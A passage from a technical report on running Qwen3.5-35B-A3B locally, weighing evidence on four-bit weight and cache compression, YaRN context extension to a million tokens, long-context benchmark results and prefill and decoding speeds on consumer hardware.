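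| IFEval (following instructions) | 91.9 | 89.4 | −2.5 | 31% |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 82.7 | −1.5 | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 74.6 | 73.5 | −1.1 | 4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.2 | 68.2 | −1.0 | 3% |
| TAU2-Bench | 81.2 | 79.6 | −1.6 | 9% |
| MMLU-ProX (29 languages) | 81.0 | 78.0 | −3.0 | 16% |
| AA-LCR | 58.5 | 57.0 | −1.5 | 4% |
| LongBench v2 | 59.0 | 58.2 | −0.8 | 2% |

All 37 text scores in AxionML's table fall. Excluding CodeForces, which uses a different scale, they fall by an average of 1.4 points. The vision scores fall by similar amounts, up to three points, although AxionML left the image part of the model uncompressed. NVFP4 is harsher than GGUF compression in one respect, because it rounds the intermediate results as well as the weights.

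Several details cast doubt on these figures. AxionML both made and tested the file, and its scores for the original are the ones Qwen published, so it probably ran only the compressed copy. Chance alone should have pushed a few of the compressed copy's 37 scores above the original's. Three vision results, with two scores each, match Qwen's to the last decimal. AxionML also lists a CodeForces rating "evaluated on our own query set", but that wording is Qwen's footnote and refers to problems Qwen chose.

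The SWE-bench score is especially hard to accept. AxionML lists 68.2 per cent for the four-bit copy, but in an independent test, *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3*, the computer security researcher Schwartz (2026) got no more than 46.0 from the uncompressed model. Schwartz didn't test a four-bit file, but runs with llama.cpp scored 36.2 per cent at 16 bits, 40.4 at eight and 38.8 at five. The 16-bit version scored lowest because it ran out of time on 275 of the 500 tasks, while the compressed ones did so on about ten.

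Better-controlled results exist for the successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the same size and layout. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-NVFP4* compares three NVFP4 copies, two of its own and one from Nvidia, with the 16-bit original. On MMLU-Pro, the copies scored between 85.58 and 85.85, and the original scored 85.75. All three copies beat the original on GPQA, by 0.4 to 1.4 points, and trailed it by less than a point on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. These differences are small enough to be noise. Unsloth advertises its copies as faster than Nvidia's, but not as more accurate.

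Marie, who tests other people's files for a newsletter, tested compressed versions of Qwen3.5 35B and three other sizes on science, programming, mathematics and general knowledge questions. Marie concluded that "Q4 overall is very safe", that three bits are sometimes too few, and that users should avoid two-bit files. The two-bit files still did well on the easy mathematics questions, so a casual user might not notice the damage. Marie stopped each answer at 32,000 tokens and warned that longer answers would be worse because errors build up.

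Smaller models seem to lose more. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Quantize the Target, Quantize the Drafter*, tested another uploader's four-bit copy of Qwen3.5-4B. It scored lower than the original by 2.5 points on MMLU-Pro, 2.0 on IFEval and 2.6 on GPQA Diamond. They then trained the compressed model to match the original's probabilities by minimizing KL divergence, which recovered all of the lost points on IFEval and some on the other two.

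### Unsloth's divergence tests and revisions

Unsloth measured the divergence of 29 compressed files of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, its own and those of four other uploaders. A selection:

| File | Maker | Average divergence | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_K_XL | Unsloth | 0.0026 | 0.10 |
| Q5_K_XL | Unsloth | 0.0069 | 0.24 |
| Q4_K_M | AesSedai | 0.0096 | 0.32 |
| Q4_K_XL | Unsloth | 0.0137 | 0.41 |
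| Q4_K_M | bartowski | 0.0182 | 0.58 |
| Q4_K_M | Unsloth | 0.0192 | 0.55 |
| MXFP4_MOE | Unsloth | 0.0272 | 0.78 |
| Q3_K_XL | Unsloth | 0.0308 | 0.95 |
| IQ2_XXS | Unsloth | 0.1846 | 4.22 |

Unsloth's figures look reliable, even though it competes with the other makers in the table. AesSedai tested three of its own files and got averages within about three per cent of Unsloth's. The best four-bit result in Unsloth's table also belongs to an AesSedai file, though that file is one of the largest in the four-bit group.

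Divergence rises slowly as precision drops to four bits and steeply below three, but it is only a rough guide to how well a model performs tasks. Unsloth cites tests by Marie on a different model, MiniMax-M2.5, in which a two-bit Unsloth file scored higher than a larger three-bit AesSedai file on programming and knowledge questions despite having higher divergence. Schwartz also found that divergence did not reliably predict how well compressed copies of Qwen3.5-2B did at programming.

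Unsloth revised its files twice in the ten days after the model's release. The notes on its model card, in a copy that arvvvvvv posted as *axelle*, date the first revision to 27 February. Unsloth removed MXFP4, which it had used for some of the tables, from its Q2_K_XL, Q3_K_XL and Q4_K_XL files. Its tests had shown that MXFP4 did much worse than Q4_K on several attention and DeltaNet tables and saved only a quarter of a bit per weight. It kept one file, MXFP4_MOE, for people who want that format. The same update fixed a fault in the tool-call template that affected every maker's files. The fault was unrelated to compression, though a user could easily have confused the two.

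The revision of 5 March reduced rare large errors. Before it, the Q4_K_XL file had a maximum divergence of 5.894, worse than the three-bit file's 5.505, although its average divergence was less than half the three-bit file's. If the original model were certain of a token, a divergence of 5.894 would mean that the compressed model gave that token a probability of only 0.3 per cent. The revision used a new method and new calibration data and made the file slightly larger. The maximum fell to 2.877, which corresponds to a probability of 5.6 per cent. People who downloaded the four-bit file in the model's first week therefore had a noticeably worse version than the revised one.

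A well-made four-bit file of the weights can fairly be called "near-lossless". It probably lowers scores on most benchmarks by somewhere between nothing measurable and about two points, and produces an occasional bad token. The evidence comes mostly from short and medium-length texts.

### Why keys are more fragile than values

The KV cache is harder to compress well because the software has to round each key and value as it arrives, without being able to analyze them beforehand. Rounding also affects keys and values differently.

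In a full-attention layer, a token's weight in the result is proportional to the exponential of its score, which is the product of the query and the token's key. If rounding a key raises its token's score by 0.5, the token's weight relative to the others grows by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the layer may draw on the wrong passage. Errors in the values do less harm, because the layer averages the values and independent errors partly cancel. *RateQuant* (2026) adds that attention heads specialised in retrieving exact items from earlier text are especially sensitive, because they depend on a precise match between key and query.

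### How TurboQuant works

*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed mainly at Google, that reduces the harm from outliers by rotating each key or value before rounding it. The rotation spreads a large number over the whole list. For example, one rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which is easy to store with one scale. Rotation doesn't change the scores as long as the software rotates the query the same way.

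After a random rotation, the numbers in a long list follow almost the same bell curve whatever they were before. The designers could therefore work out the best levels in advance. *PolyKV* (2026) lists the eight levels for three bits as ±0.245, ±0.756, ±1.344 and ±2.152, in units of the curve's standard deviation. Zandieh and colleagues prove that the expected squared error, for a list of length one, is at most

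(√3 π / 2) × 1/4ᵇ

where b is the number of bits. No method can do better than 1/4ᵇ in the worst case, so TurboQuant is within a factor of 2.7 of the optimum. The error is about 0.03 at three bits and 0.009 at four.

The original design uses one of its bits to remove a systematic bias from the scores. Engineers at AMD found that this step slowed the model without making it more accurate, and left it out of their four-bit version. They also replaced the random rotation with a fixed one that was faster and more accurate.

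Zandieh and colleagues reported no loss of quality at 3.5 bits. On LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.06 with a full cache, the same with TurboQuant at 3.5 bits, and 49.44 at 2.5 bits. With TurboQuant, the model also found a sentence hidden in up to 104,000 tokens as reliably as with a full cache. But finding one distinctive sentence is among the easiest long-context tasks, and the model was small and already old.

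### Tests of compressed caches

A harder test gave a less favourable result. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques of the software company Red Hat used a retrieval task spread over many rounds of conversation, with up to 256,000 tokens. They couldn't include Qwen3.5 because the TurboQuant software they used did not yet support hybrid models. The table shows their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the older model without the hybrid design. The score combines accuracy at all lengths tested.

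| Cache format | Score |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 45.8 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 43.1 |
| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys, 4-bit values | 43.0 |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit keys and values | 42.3 |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit keys, 4-bit values | 33.5 |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit keys and values | 31.2 |

Cutting the keys from four bits to three lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, while doing the same to the values lowered it by only another 2.3. Most of the loss appeared between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. On reasoning tests with the "Thinking" version of the same model, the four-bit cache kept 96 per cent of the original's accuracy, while three-bit keys reduced accuracy by around 20 points. The 450,000-token setup on an RTX 5090 uses a three-bit cache, so reaching that length may have reduced its accuracy.

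Cache compression might harm hybrid models less, since most of their layers have no cache to compress. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) tested this on the two smallest Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. A four-bit cache raised the average prediction error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) by only 0.023 and 0.011, respectively. Compressing the DeltaNet tables to four bits raised it by 1.03 and 1.81, enough to severely degrade the models. Users have no reason to compress the tables, because they take up so little memory. The cache and tables together took up less than 16 MB before compression, so the test texts must have been short.

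Results on ordinary benchmarks are also good. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on its hybrid models, compares four-bit and eight-bit caches in a model with four-bit weights. The median score over 35 benchmarks was 99.36 per cent of the reference with the four-bit cache and 99.52 per cent with the eight-bit one. The reference had 16-bit weights but also used an eight-bit cache. Marie's *Qwen3.6-27B KV Cache Quantization in vLLM* (2026) tested three four-bit formats, including TurboQuant, on the dense 27B successor and found "virtually no loss in accuracy".

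The most relevant test for the 35B model is localbench's *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, which used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with uncompressed weights and changed only the cache. The tester did not make the files. With an eight-bit cache, the average divergence was 0.039. At four bits, it was between 0.087 and 0.117 for the 35B model and the dense 27B version. Google's Gemma 4 26B diverged far more, by 0.377 at eight bits and 1.088 at four, so Qwen's design seems robust by comparison. These figures are not comparable with Unsloth's, which come from different texts.

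Nearly all of the damage to the Qwen models occurred in long documents, where the divergence reached 0.142 at eight bits and 0.581 at four. If the original model gave one token a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, a divergence of 0.58 would mean that the compressed version had reduced the first to about 39 per cent. A few very bad passages may account for some of the average. The whole test set had about 250,000 tokens in six categories, so the "long" documents were much shorter than the advertised context window. According to localbench, the errors from compressed weights add to those from the cache.

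With this model, an eight-bit cache is close to lossless for most work but loses a little accuracy on long documents. A four-bit cache does well on ordinary benchmarks, but "near-lossless" overstates its accuracy on long documents, which are the reason to compress the cache. The longest texts for which any of these testers reports a separate result had 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of the million that VentureBeat described.

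## How well the model uses very long inputs

A program can accept a million tokens if its length setting allows it and there is enough memory, but the model may still fail to find the right passage or draw a sound conclusion from the whole text. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, the older Qwen model without the hybrid design, on inputs of up to four times its native 256K tokens, without adjusting the model. Its score on a set of long-text tasks fell from 74.7 per cent at 256K tokens to 26.8 per cent at a million.

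Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has the same native length, so it also needs its position signals rescaled, and Qwen recommends YaRN for this.

### How rotary positions work

In a full-attention layer, the score between a query and a key is the dot product of two lists of numbers, which does not by itself depend on where the two tokens are in the text. Qwen's models add position information with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which takes numbers from each list in pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position.

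Suppose a pair turns by an angle θ per token. The model turns a query at position m by mθ and a key at position n by nθ. The pair then contributes

|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n) θ)

to the score, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two points' arrows from the centre and φ is the angle between them before the rotation. Only the distance m − n matters, so a phrase works the same way on page 3 as on page 300.

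The pairs turn at different speeds. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens but soon return to the same angle, while slow pairs distinguish distant parts of the text. According to Qwen's model card for the 27B model, each head rotates 64 of its 256 numbers as 32 pairs, with speeds set by a base of 10,000,000. The 35B model presumably uses the same settings. Counting from i = 0, pair i turns by 10,000,000^(−i/32) radians per token, so each pair is about 1.65 times slower than the one before.

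| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Turns over 262,144 tokens | Turns over 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.3 | 41,722 | 166,886 |
| 11th | 968 | 271 | 1,084 |
| 22nd | 247,000 | 1.06 | 4.25 |
| 23rd | 408,000 | 0.64 | 2.57 |
| 32nd | 38 million | 0.007 | 0.028 |

The model card lists rotary position embeddings only for the full-attention layers. The DeltaNet layers process tokens in order and gradually fade older information in their memory, so they capture token order without a separate position signal.

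### Why they fail past the trained length

The first 22 pairs complete at least one full turn within the native context, so training covered all their angles. The other ten turn too slowly to do so. The 32nd turns only 2.5 degrees over 262,144 tokens, and at four times that distance it reaches 9.9 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training. The 23rd pair completes a full turn at 408,000 tokens, after which its angles for very distant tokens begin to match those for near ones. Tang and colleagues describe the resulting attention scores as erratic.

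A longer text also dilutes attention, even if all the angles are familiar. Suppose one relevant token outscores every other token by 12, so that its weight is e¹², or about 163,000, times that of any other. It receives 38 per cent of the layer's attention among 262,144 tokens but 14 per cent among 1,010,000, and the rest goes to irrelevant text. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

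A hybrid design does not remove these problems. Tang and colleagues tested Jet-Nemotron-2B, which mixes full attention with layers that have a fixed-size memory. Its native context is 32K, and without adjustment it scored 20.3 per cent at 64K and 8.5 per cent at 128K. Their method of rescaling positions raised the 128K score to 33.8 per cent.

### How YaRN rescales the positions

YaRN leaves the fast pairs unchanged, because they have already passed through every angle many times and the model uses them to tell neighbouring tokens apart. It slows the slowest pairs by a chosen factor and the pairs in between by smaller factors.

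Qwen's instructions set the factor to 4. For a token 1,048,576 positions back, the slowest pairs then rotate exactly as far as they did in training for a token 262,144 positions back, since 1,048,576 / 4 = 262,144. The 32nd pair again rotates by at most 2.5 degrees. Qwen sets the official limit slightly lower, at 1,010,000 tokens.

YaRN also widens the gaps between scores to counter the dilution (Mehta, Yin and Durrett, 2026, *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*). In the example above, multiplying all scores by 1.1 would raise the relevant token's lead from 12 to 13.2 and its share from 14 to 35 per cent.

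Extending the context with YaRN requires no new training. YaRN keeps the angles within the range used in training, but the model must still handle four times as many tokens as it was built for, along with combinations of fast and slow angles that did not occur in its training. Unsloth's guide to the December successor, Qwen4-35B-A3B, lists a native context of about a million tokens, so that model does not need YaRN to reach this length.

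### The cost on shorter texts

Qwen warns that the main open-source programs apply YaRN with the same factor to inputs of any length, which may make the model worse on shorter texts. With a factor of 4, the slowest pairs rotate as far for a token 40,000 positions back as they did in training for one 10,000 positions back. Qwen therefore advises users to turn YaRN on only for long texts and to choose the smallest factor that covers them, such as 2 for texts of about 524,288 tokens. By that rule, the 450,000-token window in the RTX 5090 setup needs a factor of about 1.7.

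Changing the factor automatically as the text grows is awkward because programs usually store keys after rotating them. Keys stored under the old factor would no longer match queries rotated under the new one.

Tang and colleagues measured the loss in performance on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used 100 questions for each of 13 tasks and repeated the test on three separately generated sets. The table gives average scores in per cent.

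| Method | 256K (native) | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 74.7 | 67.2 | 26.8 |
| YaRN | 62.2 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Jet-Long | 74.7 | 72.0 | 64.0 |

YaRN more than doubled the score at a million tokens, but it lowered the score by 12.5 points at the native length and still lowered it at twice that length. Jet-Long, which adapts its factor to the length of the text, avoided the loss. Tang and colleagues designed Jet-Long, so they had a reason to show YaRN's weaknesses, but Qwen also warns that YaRN may hurt performance on shorter texts.

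The penalty may be smaller in hybrid models, where only a quarter of the layers use rotary positions. Qwen tested an earlier hybrid, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, with YaRN switched on at every length, and it scored 98.5 per cent at 4K and 93.5 at 256K. Qwen published no scores without YaRN, but YaRN can have lowered the 4K score by at most 1.5 points, far less than 12.

Mehta and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Qwen2.5-7B, an older model with a native context of 32K. One of their tests, MRCR, requires the model to pick the right item out of several similar ones in a long conversation. Adding YaRN without training raised the score from 5.6 to 11.4 on conversations of 64K to 128K tokens, but lowered it from 46.5 to 31.9 on those of 16K to 32K. Fine-tuning the model on short conversations, with positions drawn from the longer range, raised the score on the longer conversations to 68.8. Part of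 that gain comes from training on examples of the same task, but the result still suggests that training could help the model much more than rescaling alone.

### What the long-context tests measure

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides a short fact in a long stretch of unrelated text and asks the model for it. The test shows whether the model can find the fact and copy it correctly, but little more.

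*RULER* (2024) introduced a harder set of artificial tasks that testers can generate at any length. *Jamba-1.5* (2024), a report on an early family of hybrid models, lists its 13 tasks:

- Eight are needle tasks. Some hide a single fact, and others hide many similar facts, store several values under one name, or ask for several facts at once.
- One is variable tracking. The text might state in widely separated places that A is 512, that B equals A and that C equals B, and the model must list every variable whose value is 512.
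- Two are aggregation tasks, in which the model must name the most common words in the text.
- Two are question-answering tasks, with the relevant paragraphs scattered among random ones.

AA-LCR uses real documents, such as company reports, government consultations, legal texts and academic papers. Each of its 100 questions comes with a set of documents totalling about 100,000 tokens. The model has to combine information from several places and cannot copy the answer from any one of them.

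LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. The questions cover single and multiple documents, long dialogues, code repositories, structured data, and tasks the model must learn from examples in the text. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Even experts with a search tool may need a long time to answer.

AA-LCR's inputs fit easily within the 35B model's native context, so it does not test YaRN or performance at a million tokens. LongBench v2 includes some texts longer than 1,010,000 tokens, which the tester must shorten. A single average also does not show how the score changes with length.

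### Results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B

The most direct evidence at a million tokens comes from Nvidia. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) compares the 35B model with three of Nvidia's own. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Model | RULER needle tasks, 1M tokens | AA-LCR | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 94.3 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 94.8 | 35.9 | 39.6 |
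| Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B | 98.3 | 58.3 | – |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B | 99.0 | 39.1 | 40.3 |

Nvidia measured only the first of the Qwen model's three scores. The other two are the figures Qwen had published.

Nvidia based the needle score on 400 texts, 100 for each of the four kinds of needle task. The model answered each once, with its reasoning mode off, and failed on roughly one in 18. With 400 trials, chance alone could move the score by about two points in either direction, so the Qwen model and Nemotron-3-Nano are effectively tied.

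Yang and colleagues do not state whether they used YaRN or at what precision they ran the model. They say they followed each developer's recommended settings, which for Qwen at this length include YaRN, and a score of 94.3 would be surprising without it. They do not mention compression, so they probably ran the model at 16 bits. If so, the result shows that the full-precision model can find specific facts in a million tokens, but not how well a four-bit copy would do.

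Nvidia ran its own model 16 times on each AA-LCR question and four times on each LongBench v2 question. Qwen does not say how many runs it used, but it must have averaged at least two to get its AA-LCR score of 58.5, because a single run on 100 questions would give a whole-number score. Artificial Analysis measured 55.3 on the same test, so the model gets somewhat more than four in ten of these questions wrong at a tenth of the advertised length.

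The needle score predicts the other scores poorly, so it is a bad basis for choosing a model for document work. Nemotron-Cascade-2 has the highest needle score of the four models, 99.0, but scores 19 points lower than the Qwen model on AA-LCR.

Qwen reports higher AA-LCR scores for its dense 27B model (66.1) and its 122B model (66.9) than for the 35B model. Both use far more parameters for each token, which may help them combine information. On LongBench v2, the three models score within two points of one another.

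Nvidia also ran the 35B model on CL-Bench, which tests whether a model can learn something new from the text it is given and apply it. The test has 1,899 tasks based on 500 texts, and most of the knowledge they require is absent from ordinary training data. The model scored 15.5 per cent, ahead of the two Nvidia models of similar size, which scored about 12 per cent. The low scores partly reflect strict marking, with an average of 17 criteria per task. The texts are not necessarily very long, but people who give a model a private archive often want it to learn from the material and apply it in this way.

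### How related models decline with length

Nvidia tested the 35B model only at a million tokens, and only on needle tasks. The table shows percentage scores for three related models on all 13 RULER tasks at several input lengths.

| Length | Qwen3.5-9B Base | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 97.7 | 99.0 | – |
| 16K | 97.0 | 98.0 | – |
| 32K | 96.1 | 98.7 | – |
| 64K | 93.0 | 97.6 | – |
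| 128K | 88.9 | 96.0 | – |
| 256K | 81.8 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| 512K | – | 86.9 | 96.0 |
| 1M | – | 80.3 | 91.3 |

The scores come from different testers, so the trend within each column is more reliable than the gaps between columns.

The first column comes from *TuringLLM* (2026), a report by the Chinese carmaker Xpeng on its own language model. The 9B model's error rate rose from about 2 per cent at 8K to 18 per cent at 256K. Smaller models lost more accuracy over the same range, with the 4B version falling from 96.7 to 72.6 and the 2B version from 92.2 to 65.1. All of these texts fit within the native context of the Qwen3.5 series, so a model can lose much of its accuracy before it needs YaRN. All three are base models, and the later training that the downloadable assistant has had may reduce the decline.

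Qwen3-Next is the closest relative of the 35B model in design. It has 80 billion parameters but, like the 35B model, uses about 3 billion per token, and one in four of its layers uses full attention. Qwen reports that it still scored 93.5 per cent at its native limit, then lost another 13 points by a million tokens. Qwen used only 20 questions per task at each length, 260 in all, so any single score could be off by several points, but the overall decline is much too large to be chance.

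Qwen states on the Qwen3-Next card that it validated that model at up to a million tokens with YaRN. The long-text passage in its Qwen3.5-27B card also recommends YaRN but includes no such statement, and the card gives no RULER scores.

The scores for the 122B model come from *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), an Nvidia report that uses rivals' official figures where available and otherwise public sources or Nvidia's own runs. At 91.3 per cent, the 122B model held up much better than Qwen3-Next, so the newer generation probably handles long texts better, though the 122B model also uses about three times as many parameters per token. The 35B model would plausibly score between the two on the full set of RULER tasks at a million tokens, below its 94.3 on the needle tasks alone.

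Models without rotary positions in their attention layers can decline more slowly as inputs get longer. *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter hybrid model trained on texts of up to 520K tokens. Without YaRN, the model scored 87.1 on RULER at 512K, 86.3 at a million and 81.6 at two million. It scored lower than Qwen3-Next at 128K (89.4 against 96.0), but its score fell much less after that.

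### Why finding a fact is easier than using the whole text

A needle question usually repeats words from the hidden fact. If the text says that the access code for Lisbon is 4821 and the question asks for the access code for Lisbon, the query matches one key far better than all the others. A match that strong can still stand out when attention is spread over many other tokens, and one full-attention layer may be enough to find the fact.

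Retrieval becomes much harder when the question doesn't share words with the passage that answers it. A question might ask which guest is a vegetarian when the text says only that Marta never touches meat. NoLiMa tests this kind of retrieval. *MiniCPM-SALA* reports that its model scored 54.5 on NoLiMa at 32K and 23.9 at 128K, although it scored 89.4 on RULER at 128K. Qwen3-8B scored 71.7 on RULER at 128K and 11.3 on NoLiMa.

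Similar passages also make the right one harder to find. In the MRCR test at 128K, the MiniCPM model scored 28.6 with two similar items in the conversation, 19.6 with four and 10.1 with eight. Real archives are full of near-duplicates, such as successive drafts of a contract or annual reports with the same headings, so they resemble this test more than one that hides a single odd sentence in filler.

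Errors are also more likely when an answer needs several facts. If a model finds each fact 94.3 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, it finds all five of five facts 75 per cent of the time and all ten of ten only 56 per cent of the time. When each step depends on the last, as in variable tracking, an early mistake makes the later steps wrong too. Writing out its reasoning lets the model look up facts one at a time, but each lookup can also fail.

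Aggregation tasks, such as naming the most common words in a book or the main change across ten years of reports, require a little information from every part of the text rather than one passage. Full attention can spread its weight over the whole text, but then each token contributes very little. The tables in the DeltaNet layers have a fixed size, so a longer text leaves less room for each part.

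*RULER* found this gap in 17 models tested at up to 128K tokens. Nearly all had perfect needle scores, and nearly all did worse on the other tasks as the text grew. When they failed, they typically relied on irrelevant passages, copied stretches of the input, or answered from general knowledge instead of the text. Those models date from 2024 or earlier. The best current ones do much better on RULER, but the newer scores on AA-LCR and NoLiMa show the same gap on harder material.

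Results with images are similar. Willison (2025) quotes a Qwen report on a test in which Qwen3-VL-235B had to find one important frame in a long video. With YaRN, the model succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time at a million tokens, or about two hours of video. This is an impressive retrieval result, but the test did not require the model to follow a plot.

AA-LCR alone can't show how much of the difficulty comes from length, because its document sets are all about equally long. Some of its questions would be hard even with only the relevant pages. The declines on RULER and NoLiMa are better evidence that length hurts performance, because those tasks stay the same while the text grows.

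### The advertised configuration

The setup VentureBeat described needs four-bit weights and a four-bit cache, plus YaRN to go beyond 262,144 tokens. No known test combines all three near a million tokens, though several cover part of the combination.

*Nemotron 3 Super* reports the best result for compressed weights. Nvidia's 120B model scored 91.64 on RULER at a million tokens with 16-bit weights and 91.60 with mostly four-bit weights. Its AA-LCR score fell from 58.3 to 58.1. Four-bit weights can therefore work at a million tokens with almost no loss in accuracy. But Nvidia used four-bit numbers in much of the model's training, kept its attention layers at eight or 16 bits, and used an eight-bit cache in both versions. The model also has no rotary position embeddings, so it doesn't need YaRN.

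*Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* reports perfect needle scores for Qwen3.5-4B with a four-bit cache, in tests at 4K and 16K with uncompressed weights. A crude four-bit cache can fail even on short texts. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports that simple four-bit rounding cut the variable-tracking score of Qwen3-8B, a model with unusually large outliers in its cache, from 100 per cent to 23 at 4K and 20 at 8K. On a question-answering task, the score fell from 73 to 43 at 4K and from 60 to 16 at 8K, so the loss was larger at the longer length. A more careful method using 4.9 bits per number kept the variable-tracking score at 100. The hybrid Qwen models tolerate cache rounding much better, but the tests showing this used inputs far shorter than a million tokens.

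The MiniCPM team ran a four-bit copy of its own model with a million tokens of input on an RTX 5090, which is close to the advertised hardware setup. It reported only speed for that copy, and its accuracy scores come from other setups.

The combined loss may be larger than the sum of the losses measured in separate tests, because the errors may reinforce each other. YaRN fits four times as many positions into the same range of angles in the slow pairs, so the same rounding error in a stored key blurs its position over four times the distance. Dilution also leaves a smaller margin between the right passage and competing passages, so a small error is more likely to change the answer.

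A four-bit copy may well find most distinctive facts in a million tokens, since the original does so about 94 per cent of the time. But the original is already unreliable at 100,000 tokens on questions that draw on the whole text. Nobody appears to have shown how accurate the advertised configuration is on either kind of task.

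## How fast it runs as the input grows

The user waits while the model reads the input (prefill) and then while it writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). Yang and Armour (2026) explain in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* that computing power usually limits prefill speed. Memory speed often limits decoding when a machine serves only a few requests at once, as a home computer does.

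### What limits each stage

For each new token, the model uses each of its active parameters about once, and the hardware has to read them all from memory again. At 4.5 bits each, 3 billion parameters take up 1.7 GB. Apple's M1 Ultra chip can read 800 GB of memory per second, according to uncsoft's *Key Findings*, so reading the active parameters would limit it to about 470 tokens per second. A dense model with 35 billion parameters would have to read 19.7 GB per token, which would limit it to about 41 tokens per second.

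Actual speeds are well below these limits. In user results collected by oMLX, an M1 Ultra generated 59 tokens per second after a short input. One reason is that current models split each step into many small operations, each with its own delay. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (Dürrmeier and Lerner, 2026) counts 21 operations in one block of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, against 13 in the much older GPT-2. The mixture-of-experts design still helps a lot. With 4,000 tokens of input on an RTX 5090, Hardware Corner measured 165 tokens per second for the 35B model and 59 for the dense 27B model.

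In prefill, the software processes hundreds or thousands of tokens together and reads the weights once for the whole group. Arithmetic then takes most of the time, so compressing the weights doesn't necessarily speed up prefill. *MiniCPM-SALA* reports that its uncompressed model took 250 seconds to read a million tokens and the four-bit version took 257.

On two Macs with M3 Ultra chips, more graphics cores sped up reading and a larger model file slowed down writing. One Mac has 60 cores and ran a five-bit copy of the 35B model. The other has 80 and ran a larger file, probably with eight-bit weights. At 32K tokens, the 80-core machine read 2,083 tokens per second against the other's 1,636, and wrote 56 against 64, according to oMLX.

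### Why prefill time grows with the square of the input

Passing a token through the model's roughly 3 billion active parameters takes about 3 billion multiplications, however long the text is.

Each new token takes more attention work as the number of earlier tokens grows. In a full-attention layer, each of the 16 query heads uses 256 multiplications to compare the new token with an earlier token's key and another 256 to weight that token's value. Over the ten full-attention layers, this makes 10 × 16 × 512 = 81,920 multiplications per earlier token. At the 37,000th token, attention therefore takes about 3 billion multiplications, about as much work as everything else the model computes for that token.

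On average, a token in an input of N tokens has N/2 tokens before it, so the total is roughly

3,000,000,000 × N + 40,960 × N²

At 73,000 tokens, attention's N² term equals the rest of the work. At a million, it accounts for 93 per cent of the total, although only a quarter of the layers use full attention. Quadrupling the input from 262,144 tokens to 1,048,576 increases the total work about 13 times. The 30 DeltaNet layers keep the N² term smaller than it would be if every layer used full attention.

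Decoding slows more gently, because each new token needs only one pass over the cache. A 16-bit cache is as large as the active parameters at about 82,000 tokens and about 12 times as large at a million.

### Speeds on graphics cards

Hardware Corner tested four-bit copies of the model with llama.cpp at several context lengths. Speeds are in tokens per second. The site calculated the waiting times by dividing each context length by the prefill speed.

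| Input | RTX 5090: prefill | Decoding | Wait | RTX 3090: prefill | Decoding | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 6,605 | 165 | 0.6 s | 2,622 | 111 | 1.5 s |
| 16K | 6,142 | 148 | 2.6 s | 2,381 | 107 | 6.7 s |
| 32K | 5,611 | 143 | 5.8 s | 2,121 | 101 | 15 s |
| 65K | 4,624 | 134 | 14 s | 1,749 | 93 | 37 s |
| 131K | 3,242 | 118 | 40 s | 1,288 | 79 | 102 s |
| 262K | 2,003 | 97 | 131 s | – | – | – |

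On the RTX 5090, prefill at 262K tokens runs at less than a third of its speed at 4K, while decoding keeps almost 60 per cent of its 4K speed.

The longer waits in the table may be too high. Dividing the input length by the speed gives the correct wait only if the speed is an average over the whole input. The site may instead have measured the speed after that many tokens were already in the cache, in which case the earlier tokens went faster. A separate run on the RTX 3090 suggests that it did. That run took 274 seconds to process 260,000 tokens and write an answer, even with some of the model moved to ordinary memory. If the table's speeds are averages, their trend predicts 307 seconds for processing the input alone, with the whole model on the card.

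AMD's Strix Halo, a processor that shares memory with its graphics unit, is much slower. With eight-bit weights, its prefill speed fell from 960 tokens per second at 4K to 250 at 131K. By the site's method, the wait at 131K is almost nine minutes.

### Speeds on Apple computers

oMLX is a program for running models on Apple computers, and its users can publish their benchmark results. One M1 Ultra with 64 GB of memory took 252 seconds to read 200,000 tokens and then wrote 31 per second. The table compares that run with one on the same kind of machine from oMLX's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-5bit*. The 195K row stands for 200,000 tokens.

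| Input | 4-bit run: prefill | Decoding | Wait | 5-bit run: prefill | Decoding | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
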